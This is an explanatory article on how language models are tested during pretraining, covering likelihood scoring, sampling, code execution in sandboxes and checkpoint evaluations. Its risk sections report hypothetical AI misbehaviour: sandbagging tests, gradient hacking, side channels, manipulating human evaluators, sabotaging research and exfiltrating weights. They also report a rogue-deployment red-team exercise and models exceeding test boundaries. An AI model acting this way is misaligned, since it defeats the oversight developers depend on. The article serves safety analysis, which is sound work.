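# Text generation and code execution in evaluations run during pretraining

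## How a language model is tested while it is still being pretrained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, a training program runs the network on trillions of words of existing text, such as web pages, academic papers and computer code, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. This can take weeks, and developers test the unfinished model along the way. The tests range from reading off a few probabilities to having the model write small computer programs and running them.

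A model seems unable to affect the outside world during pretraining alone, since it only predicts text that already exists. Whether that is still true when the model is tested during pretraining depends on details of how the training and testing work.

### One step of pretraining

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" as the next word. A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. The training program then looks up the next word in the document. Here it is "all", so the loss at this position is the negative base-2 logarithm of 0.44, or about 1.2 bits. If the next word had been "that",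 the loss would have been about 3.6 bits. The probabilities of the other words are not used in the calculation.

In one training step, the program does this at every position in a large batch of text, averages the losses, works out how a small change to each weight would raise or lower that average, and nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. For the larger one, each batch held 8 million tokens and the main stretch of pretraining covered 5.5 trillion, so it took nearly 700,000 steps. The models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models with their data and code, so more of their training process is public than for most models.

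The model doesn't write any text during the step. After scoring the prediction for the sixth word, the program moves on to the seventh using the document's own sixth word, even if the model gave another word a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. The program uses the probabilities to calculate the loss and then discards them, without picking out the most probable word. The step produces only slightly different weights and a loss figure in a log.

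This implies the causal isolation claim, that a model in pretraining cannot affect the world outside its training run. Steven Byrnes gave an early version of the idea in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a post from the GPT-2 era. In reinforcement learning, he wrote, developers optimise a whole system, including an output channel that affects the world. In self-supervised learning, which includes pretraining, they get something closer to a bare model of the world. Its only outputs are guesses about hidden parts of a file, and people attach any more useful channel separately. Byrnes labelled the post as brainstorming and later added that he was no longer excited about building safe question-answering systems this way, but his point about how training works does not depend on that proposal.

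The claim does not mean that the weights are harmless. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, points out that a trained model can be stolen even if its developer stops using it. The claim also does not hold for every use of a predictor. Byrnes's follow-up post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, considers a predictor placed in an interactive environment, by accident or on purpose. If the system models those interactions, it can start to give manipulative answers instead of accurate ones. Ordinary pretraining involves no such interaction, because the model's predictions do not change the documents. A test need not create that loop either, since the weights normally stay fixed while it runs, but it can act on the model's output, for example by running code the model writes.

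### Stages and checkpoints

The training data changes over the course of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues began with a broad mixture of web text, scientific papers and code. They then used 100 billion tokens of selected material for mid-training, with a heavy share of mathematics, code, questions with answers, instructions and worked reasoning, and finished with a short stage on long documents. All three stages use the same next-token step. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has had no separate training as an assistant.

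In post-training, developers train the base model on examples of instructions and good responses, then on judgements of which responses are better, and often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training program rewards the good ones. Writing is then part of the training, so the isolation claim does not apply to post-training. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days and the first round of post-training about nine.

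Mid-training is short but changes a model a great deal. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports scores for two models on the same suite of base-model tests before and after mid-training. One, modelled on Qwen3.5, rose from 27.9 to 46.3, and the other, modelled on Olmo 3, rose from 26.2 to 40.5. The comparison is imperfect because the later tests allowed longer inputs. Still, the phrase "a model in pretraining" covers models of very different ability, and the more capable ones come late in pretraining.

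Throughout the run, the training program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Engineers need them to resume training after a crash. People can also use them to test the model separately from the training run, at any later time. The Allen Institute publishes all its intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a partly trained model and generate text with it.

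### Inside the training program, or in a separate job

Some tests run inside the training program, which pauses training at set intervals, tests the weights already in memory, and then resumes. The Allen Institute's training code does this in a module shown in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.evaluator_callback*. The module fetches a batch of fixed test text, passes it through the model without computing weight changes, and compares the resulting probabilities with the text. It then logs metrics such as accuracy and loss. The module has no code that generates text by choosing a token and feeding it back to the model.

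Other tests run as separate jobs, in which a second program, often on other machines, loads a saved checkpoint and tests it during training or long after it ends. *How2Everything* (2026) tested saved checkpoints of several Olmo models this way, using a benchmark of how-to instructions. At step 20,000, the smallest model, with one billion parameters, wrote 248 tokens per answer on average but scored only 0.06, so almost none of its text was useful as instructions. By the last checkpoint of its main pretraining stage, around step 1.9 million, it scored 1.59 with answers a third as long, and after mid-training it scored 6.39. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 43.16 after post-training.

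A test that runs inside the training program, or "in the loop", may only score fixed text or may have the model write its own. The documentation of Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, shows how to attach multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems that call for a written answer, and programming problems to a single pretraining run of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model writes its code during the run, and the engineer then executes that code in a separate procedure to get the final scores. The writing and the execution can therefore happen at different times and on different machines.

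### One question, tested three ways

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unfinished model has learned which gas plants take in to make sugar.

The least intrusive method is likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing and the test program supplies every token, as in training. The program gives the model the question together with each of two candidate answers in turn, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer. It then adds the logarithms of those probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, to get one total per candidate. For example, "carbon dioxide" might get −2.0 in base-2 logarithms (−1.5 for "carbon" and −0.5 for "dioxide"), a probability of 25%, while "oxygen" gets −3.5, or about 9%. The program takes "carbon dioxide" as the model's choice because its total is higher, and marks the question correct.

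Right or wrong is a coarse measure, so developers often record bits per byte as well:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / B

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the n tokens of a text, each given the tokens before it, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A byte is one character in plain English text. "Carbon dioxide" is 14 bytes long, so its score is 2.0 / 14, or 0.14 bits per byte. A lower score is better. Software usually computes the loss in natural logarithms. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) converts this to bits per byte by dividing the average loss per token by the natural logarithm of 2, then multiplying by the number of tokens over the number of bytes. In the example, the average natural-log loss is 0.69 per token, and 0.69 / 0.69 × 2 / 14 is again 0.14.

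Bytes are a better unit of length than tokens because different tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures per byte so that it can compare models that read raw bytes with models that use a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Dividing by length can also change which answer scores best. If the two totals in the example were swapped, so that "carbon dioxide" got −3.5 and "oxygen" got −2.0, the wrong answer, "oxygen", would have the higher total, but "carbon dioxide" would have the lower bits per byte, 0.25 against 0.33. OLMo-core has labels for both plain and length-normalised accuracy.

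The same formula works on whole collections of text. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) uses it to measure prediction on text held back from training. The measurement is precise enough that running the same weights on another type of GPU changed the result by up to 0.0045. Ettinger and colleagues used bits per byte on known correct answers because small models score no better than chance on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, while the probability they give to the right answer can already be improving. Developers therefore have a good reason, apart from safety, to leave text generation out of their early tests.

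Likelihood scoring produces only a number, though a developer may change the training data after seeing it. The developer chooses both answers in advance, and the model can only give one a higher probability than the other.

A generative evaluation gives the model only the question. The model returns probabilities for the next token, and the test program draws one token from them, such as "carbon". The program adds that token to the text, passes the extended text through the model again, draws "dioxide", and continues until it reaches a stop signal or a length limit. This process, called sampling, feeds the model's own output back to it as input, whereas teacher forcing during training feeds it the real text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5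 raises the probability of the top word from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95.

The grader then compares the model's answer with the key. Because the model isn't restricted to the developer's two candidates, it may have written "carbon dioxide" or "CO2", or it may have given a correct answer and then invented a second question. The model has now produced text that no person wrote, and that text stays in a file or database until someone deletes it.

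Multiple-choice questions and short written answers say little about whether a model can program, so for that developers use execution-based evaluation. The request might be for a function that doubles a number, and the model, again by sampling, might write:

```
def double(x):
    return 2 * x
```

The test program adds a check to the model's code, such as whether `double(3)` equals 6, and runs both in a Python interpreter. If the check passes, the answer counts as correct. Developers often draw several answers per problem and estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers works. Base models do well enough on these tests to make them worth running. The larger Olmo 3 base model scored 65.8 on HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python problems.

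The evaluation now involves a running process, for a fraction of a second, as well as stored text and a score. The process can do whatever the surrounding system permits, which may include reading files, opening network connections or starting other programs. If the second line contains an instruction to delete a directory, the interpreter will carry that out too. Developers therefore run such code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from the host computer, other systems and the internet.

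Sandboxes vary, and at least one leading developer has found its own inadequate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It now requires stronger isolation for code that models write. The same rule covers software that a model's output could compromise while processing it, since text can do harm even if it is never run as code. These measures concern OpenAI's most capable models and are not specific to pretraining, but they are relevant because testing a base model's code also means executing it.

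How far testing undoes the isolation of a pretraining run therefore depends largely on what developers do in practice. It depends on how often they have an unfinished model generate text when scoring fixed text would do, and on whether the output is read by a string-matching program, another model or a person. If they run the model's code, it also depends on how well the sandbox contains it.

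## Three views of the risk from testing mid-run

Some people think that tests on an unfinished model add almost no risk. Others think that danger begins when a developer samples from the model, whatever the purpose. A third group worries more about what developers miss by testing too little. Most of the published arguments are about unreleased models in general, so some parts apply better than others to a half-trained base model.

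### The tests add almost no risk

The case for this view starts with how little information most tests extract from a model. In likelihood scoring, the developer supplies every word and the model returns only probabilities. Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and the program records whether the model got each one right. Those records hold at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about as much as a twenty-word sentence. If the developer looks only at the total score, the 1,001 possible totals hold about 10 bits. Measures such as bits per byte add only a few decimal places. A model could therefore convey very little through its test scores, and nobody would be looking for a message there.

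A generative evaluation lets the model output more, but the answer is often only a few words or lines, and a program grades it. If the program checks whether the answer contains "carbon dioxide", the answer's eloquence doesn't affect the result.

The model is also unlikely to cause harm. Early in training it lacks the skill. For example, a one-billion-parameter Olmo model was still writing almost useless instructions at step 20,000. One argument is that it may also lack a motive, because a base model has learned to continue documents and so has little reason to scheme (hide aims of its own from its developers).

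In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, a speaker worried that models that reason at length, out of sight, before they answer could deliberately game a test. A model that first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning could work out that it is being tested and play down its abilities. The speaker said evaluators don't really worry about this when a model can do no more thinking than a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from the input text to the probabilities for the next token.

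This is reassuring about likelihood scoring and one-word answers, but less so about a late checkpoint on a test that asks for worked solutions, because mid-training data can include a lot of worked reasoning, as it did for Olmo 3.

Precautions also take money and time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it introduced in 2026 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and reports that tighter security in its research environments was very expensive and caused long delays. Someone who thinks mid-run tests are harmless would see no benefit in spending like that on a small base model.

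### Sampling is where the danger begins

An online forum exchange from when GPT-5 was still hypothetical states this view directly. One participant asked what good it does to test a model that already exists, and whether it would already be too late if the new model could persuade anybody of anything and wanted to destroy the world. They also wondered whether developers really have no idea what a model is like until training ends.

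The reply was that a language model by itself is only a description of a mathematical function that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next token. Most of the danger comes from people evaluating the function on particular inputs, usually many times by sampling, and connecting the outputs to something that can act on the world, such as an internet connection or a person who reads them. Developers can also test a partly trained model at any point during training, with progressively harder questions and longer outputs.

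By this reasoning, likelihood scoring is the safest way to test a model in pretraining, and running its code is the riskiest.

Another participant found it implausible that a model could carry out a devious plan in a single forward pass. The person who replied agreed that the architectures of the time couldn't do this, but said that each pass needs only enough of the plan to work out the next action. They compared a pass to a single human thought, which is rarely dangerous by itself even when it is part of a dangerous chain of thoughts.

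Sampling makes such a chain possible because each pass builds on text the model wrote. In likelihood scoring, the model can't write text for later passes to use.

The author also considered a more extreme possibility, that a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous on almost any input, even during training when no human is looking at the outputs. It might engage in gradient hacking, behaving in a way that steers how training changes its weights. Or it might exploit a side channel, an unintended route for information out of a computer, such as the timing of its operations. If so, even likelihood scoring would carry some risk. The author conceded, though, that almost everyone training the most advanced models thought such failures pretty unlikely, if they thought about them at all. This is less reassuring if some developers had never considered these failures, because they would have no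 informed opinion about how likely they are.

The author also suggested that inside a sandbox, the next step of any plan, devious or not, would probably be just to output a plausible prediction. If so, ordinary behavior in a sandbox is weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere. This is a problem both for people who rely on tests to show that a model is safe and for people who worry about the tests themselves.

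The reply's most unusual proposal was that developers may eventually need to treat the people who evaluate checkpoints as part of the sandbox border. A person who reads a program's output can talk to colleagues and has access to files and networks that the sandbox keeps from the program. If a model were capable of superhuman manipulation, the sandbox would be only as strong as that reader's judgement. The author presented this as a concern for future models and did not say how to contain a human evaluator.

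Running model-generated code can cause harm even if the model isn't superhumanly persuasive. *The Missing Half* (2026), a paper on safety risks that arise during training, describes experiments in which researchers ran such code and checked whether it changed files or filled up storage. They also searched the code for operations that would waste processor time, exhaust memory or reach a network. Models behaved harmfully in response to an explicit instruction in one case and to implicit hints in another. The case with hints is more relevant to routine tests, because ordinary programming benchmarks don't include instructions to misbehave. The researchers also had to allow for innocent explanations, because a weak model may create an enormous array as a clumsy way of solving the problem.

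The forum reply's author guessed that large developers had standard procedures for testing partly trained models, but used them to measure ability and did not see a few tokens from a heavily sandboxed test as a possible hazard. OpenAI has since moved some way towards treating them as one, at least for its strongest models. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token the model samples, and passes possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the one it calls Sol. The condition about tools closely matches the forum argument, since in both the risk comes from sampling combined with some means of acting.

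### Too little testing is the bigger danger

METR made the case for this view in January 2025, arguing that a powerful AI model can endanger the public even if its developer only possesses it or uses it internally. METR compared testing a model just before release to safety testing for consumer products. Carmakers crash-test cars and toymakers check for choking hazards before a product goes on sale, because the main danger is to the customer. The same timing makes sense for AI if most of the harm comes from malicious users or mass adoption.

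A model could cause harm before release if it were stolen or if the developer's own staff misused it. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended. METR's examples are a model that sabotages further AI research, copies its weights off the company's hardware, or recruits human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR added that such behavior could occur even during training or fine-tuning. A test scheduled for the week before release would come too late to prevent any of this.

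METR also argued that training is harder to undo than use. Withdrawing a model from the public ends the risk from outside customers, and telling staff to stop using it ends the risk from internal use, but the model can still be stolen. METR therefore compared powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment.

METR therefore recommended that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and not build one that their safeguards can't handle. It said they should keep the tests before release but also test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at a minimum before staff use the model widely. It also asked for better monitoring, stronger protection of weights and more disclosure.

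That minimum falls well after pretraining, so METR's argument doesn't by itself require tests on half-trained checkpoints. The case for those tests depends on how fast models change during a run. A base model can gain a lot of ability in a short stretch of mid-training, and a developer who tests only the finished model will learn of it late. Widely spaced tests cause a similar delay. If a developer tests only after each fourfold increase in training compute, a model with three times the compute of the last one tested can go unchecked.

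Early tests might also catch a model that is dangerous but not yet good at hiding it. A participant in the same forum discussion hoped that a developer would find that a model could, say, break into most computers on the internet, and would announce it, giving governments a reason to impose much stricter security on later models. The participant thought that dangerous cybersecurity skills were fairly near and that the first models to have them probably wouldn't hide them, but gave some version of this plan only a 10–30% chance of saving humanity.

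Something like the first part of that sequence happened in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities, a danger threshold in its safety policy. In response, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for reinforcement learning and evaluations, and kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met a stricter security standard. But Astra already had advanced agentic programming skills, so the episode supports testing before release more clearly than testing halfway through pretraining.

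OpenAI also announced that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior "throughout all of training". Aligned behavior means that a system acts as its developers intend and responds to human oversight. Taken literally, the requirement covers pretraining, but the steps OpenAI described were mostly about reinforcement learning. They were a two-week pause for its latest models intended for release, and a hold on its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

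Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. These include how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The essay is a sequel to one from September that called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the sequel, Amodei proposes laws that would require testing and auditing, along with embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access much like an employee's.

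The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong. In it, Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, including better protection of the model's weights. No incident prompted the delay.

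One reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that such a public false claim would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

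The delay is good evidence that a leading developer thinks the decision to start pretraining needs its own safety standards, but much weaker evidence about mid-run tests. Amodei's reasons are that someone could steal the weights and that the model's alignment needs to be better, and both apply whether or not the unfinished model writes any text.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to extend its work beyond individual releases by assessing the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a later exercise in which a red-teamer, a person who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, spent three weeks inside Anthropic. The task was to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without the company stopping it. Such an assessment can include models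 with no release date, which a test tied to a release would miss.

In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, a series of short posts on the Alignment Forum, nostalgebraist worries, however, that more tests don't automatically mean more knowledge. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models describes running the same tests on many snapshots during training and using the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist suspects an unstated rule that training continues until the model passes enough of the tests. Any model released under such a rule would pass most of them, so nostalgebraist doubts that the tests would stop the release of a misaligned model.

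This is a serious problem for tests of good behavior, because developers have a strong incentive to train against a bad result. It matters less for a test of whether a base model can write working exploits, provided the developer only reads the score. Developers could also keep some tests out of training decisions and use them only as a check, though this takes discipline when a run is expensive and the result is bad.

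### More tests, tighter containment

A person can support both more testing of unfinished models and better containment of those tests. METR recommends earlier testing and stronger security in the same list. OpenAI wants more evidence of alignment and stricter isolation for code that models generate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies needed to use the time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. Even the forum reply that attributes the danger to sampling does not call for ending tests on partly trained models.

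Likelihood scoring can show that a model is getting better at predicting correct code, but not whether it would find a way into a computer network if it had the tools. To find out, a developer has to let the model write, and usually has to run what it writes. The tests that would reveal the most about danger therefore also need the most containment. Some testers deliberately lower a model's safeguards to see its full ability, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners.

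How much this matters for pretraining depends on how often developers sample from unfinished models and where the output goes. If they rely almost entirely on likelihood scoring, the argument about sampling applies to very little of their testing.

The remaining disagreement is about the model. A test is dangerous only if the model can do harm, intentionally or by accident, and its output can reach something important. If either condition fails, the test is nearly harmless. The case for more testing depends on how quickly dangerous skills appear during a run and whether a test partway through would detect them.

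## How often unfinished models generate text

Published training code tests a model throughout pretraining, often every few hundred or few thousand steps, and most of those tests only score fixed text. Tests in which the model writes answers usually run less often, or on saved checkpoints outside the training program. However, some training programs routinely have the model write a few words, and at least one company documents a setup in which an unfinished model writes whole programs every 1,000 steps.

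### Tests inside the training program

The evaluator in OLMo-core, the Allen Institute's training code, only scores fixed text, and by default it runs every 1,000 steps. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, each step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so the model reads about 4.2 billion tokens between evaluations. Ettinger and colleagues trained it at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about 18 minutes on a hypothetical cluster of 500 GPUs.

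A run may not use the default setting, because an engineer using OLMo-core can choose another interval, list the exact steps at which to test, or turn the tests off. The multiple-choice tests also fail under two ways of dividing a model's calculations among GPUs, because they need the full set of next-token probabilities, and the error message includes an instruction to disable them. A very large run could therefore have fewer of these tests than a small one. But Ai2's Olmo training team does run such tests inside its training program, using tasks from the software package *OLMo-in-loop-evals* (2024), and was still releasing new versions of the package in February 2026.

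The Kempner Institute, a research centre at Harvard, limits evaluation during training even more strictly in its training program, KempnerForge. The institute's *Evaluation* gives example settings that test the model every 1,000 steps on 50 batches of text, and its *Run evaluation* gives an example that tests every 500 steps. Both examples measure only the loss. To run standard benchmarks, including multiple-choice ones, an engineer converts a saved checkpoint to another file format and starts a separate script.

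nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models, does have the model write during training, though very little. Every 2,000 steps, its default settings give the model seven prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "If 5*x + 3 = 13, then x is". The model continues each one for at most 16 tokens, and the program prints the results. That makes 112 tokens at most. The temperature is zero, so the model always picks its most probable next token and the same weights would give essentially the same text again.

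The same script also measures bits per byte on about 21 million tokens of fixed text every 250 steps. Over 2,000 steps, it scores about 168 million tokens and generates 112, a ratio of about 1.5 million to one. The printed samples don't count toward any score. They give an engineer a quick impression of whether the model has started to produce sensible sentences, which a loss figure can't show.

MosaicML, a company that makes training software, offers a similar feature as an option. Its *composer.callbacks.Generate* add-on takes a list of prompts and periodically logs the model's responses. The engineer has to supply both the prompts and the interval, so there is no default frequency. *LLM Foundry*, MosaicML's collection of training scripts, keeps its benchmark scripts in a separate folder from its training scripts. Databricks used LLM Foundry to train DBRX, a large open model, so these tools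 have been used for more than small experiments.

The clearest exception to the general pattern is the setup that Cerebras documents for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It also tests the model every 1,000 steps, but the tests can include written answers. Each callback, an add-on that the training program runs at set points, can hold only one generative task, so an engineer who wants more tasks must add a callback for each. With the settings in the fullest example, a model would write mathematical solutions and computer programs every 1,000 steps, from early in training to the end.

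This tutorial shows that the software lets a model generate text during a pretraining run, and that a few lines in a settings file determine whether it does. It doesn't show how many customers use the software that way.

### Tests on saved checkpoints

The number of checkpoints a developer saves is a poor guide to how much text the model generates. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of a small model's pretraining, so that outsiders could rerun any step and confirm that the developers had trained the model as they described. Neither saving a checkpoint nor rerunning a training step generates any text. By default, nanochat saves only one checkpoint, at the end of training, but prints text samples during training.

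Researchers can generate text later from saved checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested four checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and four of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The earliest Olmo 3 checkpoint came from step 8,000, less than 1% of the way through the first stage of training. The study sampled 32 answers to each of 200 mathematics problems from every checkpoint, or 6,400 answers per checkpoint. The developers had finished training Olmo 3 long before, so this kind of test can't break the isolation of the original run, but any harm from the text itself would be the same as if the run were still going.

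Other developers test checkpoints while training continues. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes saving checkpoints of a Polish language model at regular intervals and running Polish and English benchmarks on them. The developers used separate machines so that the tests wouldn't slow training. In their experience, a falling score usually points to a problem with the data and rarely recovers by itself, so catching it early saved a lot of computing time.

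Bielik also shows that a model early in a pretraining run isn't always weak. The team built it by enlarging Mistral 7B, which another company had already pretrained, so even the first checkpoints of the new run had a full pretraining run behind them. The new run used 198 billion tokens, with instructions and answers mixed into the data.

Marin, an open project for building language models, runs multiple-choice tests periodically inside the training program, according to its *Evaluation Overview*. Tests that need written answers, including mathematics and Python problems, go through software built for fast text generation. Marin's standard tool for these tests starts a server that holds the model, runs and records each chosen test, and then shuts the server down. Marin's instructions recommend the tool for routine tests after the fact.

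Marin's developers also had a reason to examine their model closely less often. In the middle of a run, a model scores worse than it could because the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is high. While training an 8-billion-parameter model, Marin's team lowered the rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 to get a better measure of the model's performance. They later changed this to 2,000 steps in every 20,000, and some of the test losses improved significantly. On these schedules, the best times for an expensive test come 10 or 20 times less often than a routine test run every 1,000 steps.

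The Allen Institute's *olmo-eval* (2026) describes everyday model development as a loop in which developers change the data or the design, rerun the benchmarks on each new checkpoint, and check whether the change helped. This newer testing tool makes frequent tests easier. It can compare two checkpoints question by question and estimates the smallest difference in score that a test can reliably distinguish from noise. Much of this development work happens on small experimental models before the main run begins, so a count of the text generated during one final run leaves out text from many other unfinished models.

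Some developers average the weights of several recent checkpoints and test the resulting model instead of a single checkpoint, because averaging smooths out the random changes from one step to the next. If a weight has the values 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1 in three checkpoints, the averaged model uses 1.0. OLMo-core also allows for this and includes an example of a separate label for a merged model's scores.

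An averaged model differs from the model being trained because no training step produced its weights. If training continues from the latest checkpoint, the averaged copy does not affect the rest of the run. It may score better than the checkpoint because averaging reduces noise. This helps developers follow progress, but adds a small uncertainty about what the weights currently being trained can do.

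### Why developers put off generation

The most obvious reason to limit text generation is time. Scoring an existing 300-token answer takes one pass through the model, while generating one that long takes about 300 passes, one after another. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* that a conventional generative test of Olmo 3 7B took about an hour.

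That is much longer than the 18 minutes that 1,000 training steps would take on 500 GPUs. If training stopped every 1,000 steps for a test that also took an hour on the training cluster, the cluster would spend about three-quarters of its time on tests. Running the tests elsewhere avoids the stoppage but needs more machines, and the results arrive after the model has trained for several thousand more steps.

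Noise is another problem. A model's score can go up or down between neighbouring checkpoints even while its ability is steadily improving. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, studied this in the pretraining runs of six models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints from each. They measured it as follows:

variation = n / (n − 1) × (sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring checkpoints) / |last score − first score|

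Here n is the number of checkpoints. If a score rises smoothly from 20 to 40, the changes add up to 20, the same as the overall gain, and the result is close to 1. If the score jumps up and down on its way from 20 to 40, the changes might add up to 200, and the result is about 10. One existing method, which picks 10 questions from each benchmark to save time, had an average of 28.3, so most of the movement in its scores did not reflect progress.

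Both multiple-choice scores and scores on written answers are noisy, but sampling adds noise to the latter because the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. After examining the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues replaced samples of 1,000 questions with complete sets where they could. They also dropped some benchmarks, including a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. To estimate pass@k for code, they sampled more answers to each problem.

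Noise is a reason to avoid generation in tests of unfinished models, but a developer who uses it anyway can reduce the noise by generating more. This conflicts with the goal of having unfinished models write less. Other developers have similarly chosen pass@k for mid-run tests because it gives steadier results. They also prefer benchmarks whose scores are stable during training and agree with the model's results after post-training.

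Asking a model to generate text is also of little use early in training. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, wanted to use a creativity test in which a person lists words that differ as much as possible in meaning. They found that early checkpoints could hardly follow the instructions and rarely produced suitable words. A low score would have shown that the model didn't understand the task, without measuring whether it could tell that two words were unrelated.

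The order of the training data makes this worse. Ettinger and colleagues held back question-and-answer pairs until mid-training, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test scores and would make other data sources harder to compare. A model trained this way gets most of its practice at answering questions late in pretraining. Tests that ask for written answers therefore become informative at about the same time as the model becomes more capable, which is also when its output is most likely to matter for safety.

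### What developers use in place of written answers

One substitute is to turn a writing task into a scoring task. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues gave the model a list of ten words and asked which three differed most. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the 120 possible sets of three, averaged over the six orders in which the words could appear. Because the model didn't have to write an answer, the researchers could test checkpoints that couldn't yet produce one.

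Ettinger and colleagues similarly rewrote five sets of short-answer questions as multiple choice. They also used bits per byte to choose their mixture of training data. They trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures and compared their scores. They therefore made some of the most important decisions about Olmo 3's data using tests that didn't require a model to generate text.

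Developers can also use fewer, better-chosen questions. Hofmann and colleagues propose a method that uses the results of 102 other models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It then picks each new question to suit the model's estimated ability, much as a computerised school exam gets harder when a student does well. With 10 questions per benchmark, this reduced the variation from 28.3 to 10.7. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the method was more accurate than random selection while using one-fiftieth as many questions. For benchmarks that require written answers, fewer questions would mean less generated text.

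The most direct replacement is the probe that Liu and colleagues developed. A probe is a small neural network that reads the internal activity of a larger one. In this case it estimates whether the model would answer a question correctly, before the model writes anything. It works in three stages:

1. The researchers have a checkpoint answer a set of training questions, eight times each, and record the share of correct answers. This share is an estimate of pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right.
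2. They train the probe to predict that share from the model's internal activity as it reads the question.
3. They give later checkpoints new questions, run each question through the model once, and have the probe predict the result.

The third stage takes about 3 minutes, compared with an hour for the usual test. The researchers measured the probe's accuracy using AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe would get 1. On a checkpoint from step 800,000 of Olmo 3 7B, the best probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, ranging from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on the HumanEval programming problems. A simpler prediction based on the model's loss averaged only 0.58, which supports the researchers' argument that loss is a poor substitute for testing what a model can do.

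The result for programming looks impressive, but it comes from only 64 test problems, so a different selection could easily have made it somewhat higher or lower. The probe also still requires generated text for training, with eight answers to each of about 29,500 questions across six training sets, or about 236,000 answers in total. A conventional test on the separate test questions would take about 140,000 answers at each checkpoint. The probe therefore requires less generated text overall once it covers two checkpoints, as long as it stays accurate on later ones. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on earlier checkpoints worked reasonably well on later ones.

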